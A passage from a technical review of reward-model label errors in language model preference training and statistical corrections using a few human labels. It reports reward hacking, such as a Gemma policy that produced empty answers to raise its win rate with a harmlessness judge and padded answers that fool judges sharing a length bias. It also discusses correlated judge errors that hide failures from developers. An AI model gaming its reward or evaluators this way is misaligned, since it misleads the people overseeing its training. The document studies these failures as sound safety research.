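Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than actively selected pairs in 17 of 27 comparisons across this task, helpfulness and general instructions. With Qwen2.5-7B and three GPT-5 judges, the win rate against the starting policy was 53–58% with random selection and 49–52% with active selection. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle (181 seconds versus 9).

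Under the weak DeBERTa judge, Oh and colleagues found win rates above 70%, and often above 90%, while accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Some of the trained policies answered harmless questions with unrelated text. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma's average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose from 50% to over 70% because the judge scored empty answers as harmless.

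These losses were more uneven than the averages show. For Llama with random pairs and the DeBERTa judge, the standard deviation of the accuracy change is 16 points across only three runs. If two runs were similar, the third lost about 30 points. The same calculation for the win rate suggests that this run won only about 29% of its comparisons, so a collapse does not always come with a high win rate.

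Active selection prevented such collapses in several harmlessness settings, most clearly for Gemma with the DeBERTa and Beaver judges. But on general instructions with the strong Skywork judge, Qwen3 and Gemma lost more than 9 points on average with either active selection or random pairs. With the DeBERTa judge on the same task, Llama lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs.

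These results test entrenchment only indirectly. The rule selects pairs by the policy's uncertainty and implicit margin, without using the reward model's margin. It therefore does not select for the gap between the two margins, and M_AP would rank many of its pairs low because their implicit margins are large. The experiment does show that selection can reduce the damage from a bad judge as well as increase it. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

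### Reward errors that do little harm

As mentioned earlier, some reward errors do a policy no harm or even help it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues set out the conditions in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In a simplified policy where each answer has its own parameter, reinforcement learning changes that parameter at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) its score and V the policy's current average score. An error is usually harmless if the mistaken score is below V, because the answer then loses probability anyway, unless it was the best one available. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer.

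The formula shows why a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer, and why underrating that answer helps the policy avoid this. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre answer's parameter initially grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the mediocre answer's parameter starts to fall and the best answer's grows slightly faster than before.

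Whether an error is harmless can change over repeated rounds. As the average score rises, more mistaken scores fall below it and stop mattering. But an answer that the starting policy almost never wrote may become common later, and a mistake about it then matters. Selecting fixed pairs also removes some of the protection that rarity gives in reinforcement learning, because DPO trains on a selected pair even if the policy would hardly ever write either answer.

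Shang and colleagues used these conditions to build a measure of reward model accuracy that ignores some errors that are unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measure with the improvement in true reward, using another reward model to supply the true reward. The measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The share of reversed labels in a selected set is therefore only a rough guide to how much those labels will harm the policy.

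### Win rates from a judge that shares the error

Most of these experiments use a judge model to score the trained policy, and that score can rise when people would see a decline. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, which leads a policy to pad 40% of its answers, and the judge model has the same bias. People prefer the old answer in 80% of those cases, while the judge scores the padded one higher in 80%. The other 60% of answers are ties for both. If a tie counts as half a win, the new policy's win rate is 62% according to the judge and 38% according to people.

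A more capable judge helps, but only while it remains more capable than the policy. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares judges on pairs where an answer written with a user's feedback should be better than one written without it. For answers by the small model Qwen3-8B, the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro picked the right one 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. For answers by a larger model, the same Gemini judge was right only 54.6% of the time, about the same as the larger model judging its own answers.

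Kim and colleagues found a related distortion, in which a judge underrates any model more accurate than itself because the judge marks correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. A policy that had unlearned a mistake it shared with the judge could therefore score lower for answering correctly.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine language model judges was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes is

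9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Because the judges agreed on those items, a developer looking for disagreement among them would have had no reason to check them.

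## How can a few human labels correct the reward model's labels?

Comparing judges that share an error cannot reveal it, so people have to label some of the pairs. A few hundred human labels are too few to train a policy on, but they can show how a reward model's labels differ from people's choices. A developer can then use that difference to correct the loss on all the other pairs.

### Correcting the loss with a random sample

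Suppose a reward model has labelled 10,000 pairs, and the policy's average DPO loss on them is 0.50. The developer draws 100 of these pairs at random and asks people which answer is better. On this sample, the average loss is 0.52 with the reward model's labels and 0.60 with the human labels. Prediction-powered estimation adds the difference to the loss for the whole pool:

corrected loss = 0.50 + (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.58.

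This removes the label bias in expectation. The first term, L_R, is the average loss over the pool with the reward model's labels. L_H is what the average loss would be if people had labelled every pair. Because the sample is random, the term in brackets is L_H − L_R on average, so the sum is L_H on average, however bad the reward model is.

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 0.60, which is also right on average but depends more on which 100 pairs came up. In the difference, much of this chance variation cancels. If the person and the reward model agree on a pair, its two losses are the same and it adds nothing. If they disagree, it adds

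−log σ(−m) − (−log σ(m)) = m,

where m is the policy's implicit margin in favour of the reward model's choice. Ten reversed labels with an average margin of 0.8 would produce the difference of 0.08.

The correction also changes where training stops. Suppose the reward model mislabels 30% of pairs on some kind of prompt, and the policy has the same margin m on all of them. With the reward model's labels, the loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows. The corrected loss averages −log σ(m) + 0.3m, which is lowest at m = 0.85. There the policy's predicted preference is 70%, as it would be if humans had labeled every pair.

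When the checked pairs belong to the pool, as they do here, this is also called the doubly robust loss. In statistics, a doubly robust estimate is right if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right. The developer sets the sampling probabilities, so they are right even when the reward model is wrong.

The guarantee holds for a fixed policy but can fail during training. A policy that can adjust each checked pair separately can lower the corrected loss without limit by making the margins on the reversed pairs ever more negative. With 100 checks in a pool of 10,000, a checked pair counts 100 times as much in the correction as in the rest of the loss, so the ordinary DPO term can't prevent this. The correction therefore works best when the policy learns a pattern from the checked pairs that also applies to the unchecked ones. Otherwise, stopping training early or penalising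 large margins would limit the damage.

### Which pairs to check

Random checks spend most of the human effort on labels that are right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the probability of a check vary from one example to the next. Applied to preference pairs, their method checks pair i with probability p_i and estimates the loss as

(1/N) · Σ [loss with the reward model's label + (Q_i/p_i) · (human-labelled loss − model-labelled loss)],

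where N is the number of pairs and Q_i is 1 if people checked the pair and 0 if they did not. The importance weight 1/p_i again requires every pair to have some chance of a check. With the same p_i for all pairs, the formula reduces to prediction-powered estimation.

The estimate is most precise when p_i is proportional to the typical size of the reward model's error on pairs like i. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès could use over 80% fewer labels than methods without a predictive model. For preference pairs, the gap is a natural candidate for predicting where the reward model errs.

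Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have large gaps and 30% of their labels are wrong, while the other 800 have small gaps and 5% wrong labels. That makes 60 wrong labels in the first group and 40 in the second, or 10% overall. The table compares four ways to allocate 100 checks. The standard error is for the weighted estimate of the share of wrong labels in the whole pool.

| Checks on large-gap / small-gap pairs | Wrong labels found | Standard error, in points |
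|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 30 | No valid estimate |
| 20 / 80 (the average for random checks) | 10 | 3.0 |
| 34 / 66 | 13 to 14 | 2.7 |
| 90 / 10 | 27 to 28 | 5.6 |

Checking only large-gap pairs finds the most errors, but it misses all 40 errors among the small-gap pairs and gives an estimated error rate of 30% instead of 10%. Weighting the results can't fix this, because the small-gap pairs had no chance of being checked. The 34 to 66 split gives the most precise estimate and also finds more errors than random checks. A random sample would need about 127 checks to be as precise.

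A large-gap label is six times as likely to be wrong as a small-gap label, but the best split checks large-gap pairs only about twice as often. This is because the estimate's precision depends on the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 for large-gap pairs and 0.22 for small-gap pairs. The 90 to 10 split puts too many checks on large-gap pairs. The ten small-gap checks then represent 800 pairs, so a single error among them raises the estimated error rate by 8 percentage points.

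In practice, a developer doesn't know the error rates beforehand and may overestimate how much the gap reveals about them. Li, Zrnic and Candès show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) that this can make targeted checks worse than random ones. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model that was trained on few examples and gave poor uncertainty scores. Targeted sampling gave a noisier estimate than random sampling, because some people whose answers the model predicted badly were very unlikely to be selected and therefore had very large weights.

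To fix this, they mix the targeted probabilities with a uniform one and choose the mixture that minimises the estimated variance, allowing for errors in that estimate. On the survey data, the mixture did better than either method alone. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same problem by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into checking probabilities.

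A mild preference for large gaps is fairly safe. If 10% of the labels in both groups were wrong, so that the gap did not help predict errors, the 34 to 66 split would still have a standard error of 3.1 points. Checks on small gaps also become more important as training continues, because a systematic error no longer produces a large gap once the policy has learned it.

### Checks that aim to find errors

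Some methods use human labels to replace wrong labels directly, without estimating how many remain. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, for example, correct high-conflict answers. They measure conflict as the absolute difference between an answer's reward and its log probability under the policy, after putting both on the same scale for each prompt.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a language model label every pair, then fit a reward model to these labels. If the reward model still scores the rejected answer higher, the label conflicts with what the model learned from the other pairs. The method flips the most extreme of these labels without checking them, sends the next most extreme to people, then refits the reward model and repeats the process. On one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries, this matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels.

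This filter, like others that learn from the labels they check, catches scattered mistakes but misses a consistent preference for longer answers, because the affected pairs look like the most reliable ones. To guard against this, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ask people about a few of the pairs whose labels have the largest margins in their favour. They ask about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, which is enough to show that a labelling model has misunderstood the task but probably too few to reveal a narrower bias.

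Developers can also use a reward model's known errors to find others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested each version of its reward model on pairs that people had verified. For the next round of labelling, it drew pairs from the unlabelled pool that were similar to those the model got wrong.

*CoAct*, which defines the active preference learning loop described earlier, also looks for mistakes that the model makes confidently. For each problem, the policy writes eight answers. The most common final answer becomes the preferred one and the least common the rejected one. In each round, an oracle checks 300 pairs. Some are the pairs whose preferred answer made up the smallest share of the eight. In the others, most of the policy's answers agreed, but the problem is far from those it is known to have solved, as measured in its internal representation. The policy then trains on the checked pairs,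 on the remaining high-agreement pairs with its own labels, and on new problems modelled on ones it got right.

Selecting labels by distance found many confident mistakes. In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, the oracle rejected 83–87% of the high-agreement labels that *CoAct* selected by distance, compared with 70–74% of those selected for lowest agreement within that group. Random selection found far fewer mistakes. Errors can therefore be found without relying on disagreement, which is encouraging for small-gap pairs, where the policy and the reward model may share a mistake.

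After four rounds, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.5% to 43.6%. Checking randomly chosen pairs instead gave 34.6%, and the best rival selection rule gave 39.4%. The stronger Qwen3-4B rose from 88.4% to 94.8%, compared with 93.6% for random choice and 94.6% for the best rival rule. Most of Llama's gain over random choice came from additional training data, which consisted of the policy's own labels and new problems. Without that data, the same checks gave 36.4%, little better than random checks.

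The oracle in these tests was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and all the tasks had answers that can be right or wrong. GPT-5 did about as well without the correct answers, but that is weak evidence about tasks where people's preferences are the only standard. The method also assigns no weights to the checked pairs, so their high error rate does not show how many wrong labels remain among the unchecked pairs.

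### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Whichever pairs people check, a small sample makes the correction noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that adding more model-labelled pairs cannot reduce this noise beyond a certain point, and they propose applying only part of the correction. Three averages of the training gradient enter their formula:

- g_H comes from the checked pairs with human labels.
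- g_R comes from the same pairs with the reward model's labels.
- g_U comes from the unchecked pairs, which have only the reward model's labels.

The policy's update uses

g = a · g_H + b · g_U + (1 − a − b) · g_R.

With a = 1 and b = 1, the update is g_U + (g_H − g_R), the gradient of the prediction-powered loss. With a = 0 and b = 1, the human labels have no influence. The bias of the update is (1 − a) · B, where B is the average difference between the gradients from the reward model's labels and from human labels. The value of b affects only the noise.

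Let n be the number of checked pairs, and S the variance per pair of the part of the human-labelled gradient that the model-labelled gradient cannot predict. With a = 1, the variance can't fall below S/n. With a very large number of unchecked pairs, the value of a that minimises the total error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

A good reward model has a small B, so the formula relies mostly on the reward model's labels. When the reward model is worse or there are more human labels, a moves towards 1. ABC-Align adjusts a and b automatically during training.

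The formula minimises the average error of the update, which can leave a rare mistake mostly uncorrected. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 2% of pairs, and each error shifts the gradient by one unit in the same direction. Then the bias B is 0.02. With S = 1 and 500 human labels, a is 0.17, so 83% of the bias remains.

In the main reward model experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a Llama-3.2-3B model on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the original labels on 1–10% of the pairs to stand in for human labels and randomly flipped some of the rest. ABC-Align did best in every setting. With 1% of the original labels kept and 20% of the others flipped, it ordered 77% of held-out pairs correctly. PP-SSL, an earlier method that always keeps a at 1, reached 70%, and training on the 1% alone reached 64%.

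A second experiment is more relevant because it uses actual reward models as labellers, and their systematic errors are harder to average out than random flips. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent, with original labels on 5% of the pairs. "Pooled" means training on both kinds of label without a correction.

| Labeller | Agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
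|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Pooling did harm once the labeller was poor enough, and both corrections prevented this. But some of the gain behind ABC-Align's lead may come from chance or from a side effect such as less overfitting. Labels that agree with people only half the time contain no information about preferences, yet adding them raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. ABC-Align also did better with the second-best labeller than with the best.

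Another test suggests that automatic tuning explains much of the difference from PP-SSL. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, PP-SSL reached about 64% with its own tuning and 67% with the best fixed setting. ABC-Align reached 68% with tuning and 69% with the best fixed setting. Accepting bias therefore added about two points when both methods used their best settings.

For DPO, Frankel and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, after flipping 10% of the labels on pairs without a trusted label. When 5% of the pairs had trusted labels, the policy's implicit margin ordered 72% of held-out pairs correctly with ABC-Align, 69% with PP-SSL, 67% with pooling and 64% with the trusted labels alone. When 30% had trusted labels, the figures were 75%, 72%, 70% and 68%. UltraFeedback's original labels came from a language model, so these results show that the method recovers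 a trusted set of labels but don't measure how people would judge the policy's answers.

### Estimating how often each label is wrong

A small set of trusted labels can also show which kinds of label are unreliable. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that mark single answers as good or bad, such as likes, instead of comparisons between two answers. It estimates two error rates for each answer, μ (the chance that a good answer has been marked bad) and ν (the chance that a bad answer has been marked good). To estimate them, it matches the noisy examples with similar trusted ones and adjusts the rates until the corrected labels agree with the trusted labels as closely as possible.

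They then replace the ordinary loss. If ℓ₁ is the loss when the label is "good" and ℓ₀ the loss when it is "bad", the corrected losses are

marked good: ((1 − ν) · ℓ₁ − μ · ℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

marked bad: ((1 − μ) · ℓ₀ − ν · ℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν).

For a good answer with μ = 0.3, ν = 0.1, ℓ₁ = 0.2 and ℓ₀ = 1.7, the corrected loss is −0.55 if the reward model's label is "good" and 1.95 if it is "bad". The model gives these labels 70% and 30% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.2, the same as the loss with the true label.

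In the experiments, Pan and colleagues left 5% of the labels untouched and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied with another reward model's predictions. The table shows R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. TrainRef was the strongest of 20 rival methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
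|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the benefit depends on letting the error rate differ between answers. The gain also carried over to a policy trained with the reward models. When Pan and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, its safety score on the HarmBench benchmark was 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM.

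The method requires μ + ν to be below 1, so it can't correct some systematic errors. If a reward model marks as bad every answer that expresses uncertainty, then μ is 1 and ν is 0 for those answers, and the formula divides by zero. These labels contain no information about which of the answers are good, so no reweighting of the loss can recover it. The developer would need human labels for that kind of answer.

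### Repairing the reward model

Correcting the labels on existing pairs doesn't help with answers the policy writes later, unless the developer also changes the reward model. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward function and learn a correction to add to it:

new reward = original reward + correction.

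Preference-based reward repair is a method for correcting hand-written reward functions in control tasks. Each round trains a policy on the current reward and uses preference labels to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then refits its correction to the reward using a loss with three parts. The first is the usual preference loss. The second keeps the correction close to zero on pairs that the original reward already orders correctly. The third applies to pairs that the original reward orders wrongly, and keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred behaviour so that the change mostly lowers the score of the worse one.

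In the worked pair, the long answer A scores 3.1 and the short answer B scores 1.0, but the true margin is −0.8. Either lowering A by 2.9 or raising B by 2.9 would correct the margin. The third part of the loss favours lowering A. This makes sense if most harmful errors come from overrating answers, and it avoids giving a mediocre answer a high score just because it beat a worse one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. In each, optimising the original reward led to bad behaviour, such as self-driving cars that blocked a slip road to keep the average speed high. Over three runs per environment, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy in all four. After the first round of preferences, no rival method did better. In every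 environment except traffic, the method beat each rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. Longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the insulin policy worse, so the reward still had some errors.

The simulator's true reward supplied all the preferences, and none of the tests used a language model. The approach could still suit a reward model whose errors follow a simple pattern, such as scoring long answers too high, because a small correction would then apply to every answer that fits the pattern.

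### What the human labels miss

All these methods treat the human or trusted label as correct. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 10% of pairs and an annotator is also wrong on 10%, independently. They disagree on 18% of pairs, so a developer who counts every disagreement as a reward model error overestimates the error rate by 8 points. The majority label from three such annotators is wrong on 2.8% of pairs, which lowers the disagreement to about 12%. But with three judgements per pair, a budget of 100 judgements covers only 33 pairs.

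Human labels can't correct a bias that the annotators share with the reward model. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites research that found a preference for long answers in human feedback. If hurried annotators choose the longer answer for the same reason as the reward model, the human-labelled and model-labelled losses agree, and the correction is zero. Better instructions or more time per pair may help, but more labels of the same kind would repeat the error.

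The precision of a correction depends mainly on the number of human labels. With 100 randomly sampled labels and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, whether the pool holds 10,000 pairs or a million. A correction for one kind of prompt is less precise because only a few of the labels are for that kind.

Random checks can miss rare errors entirely. If a mistake affects 1 pair in 200, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example requires about 600 checks, and one example is weak evidence of a pattern. Targeted checks can find the mistake sooner, but only if the affected pairs stand out in some way, such as by a large gap or an unfamiliar prompt.
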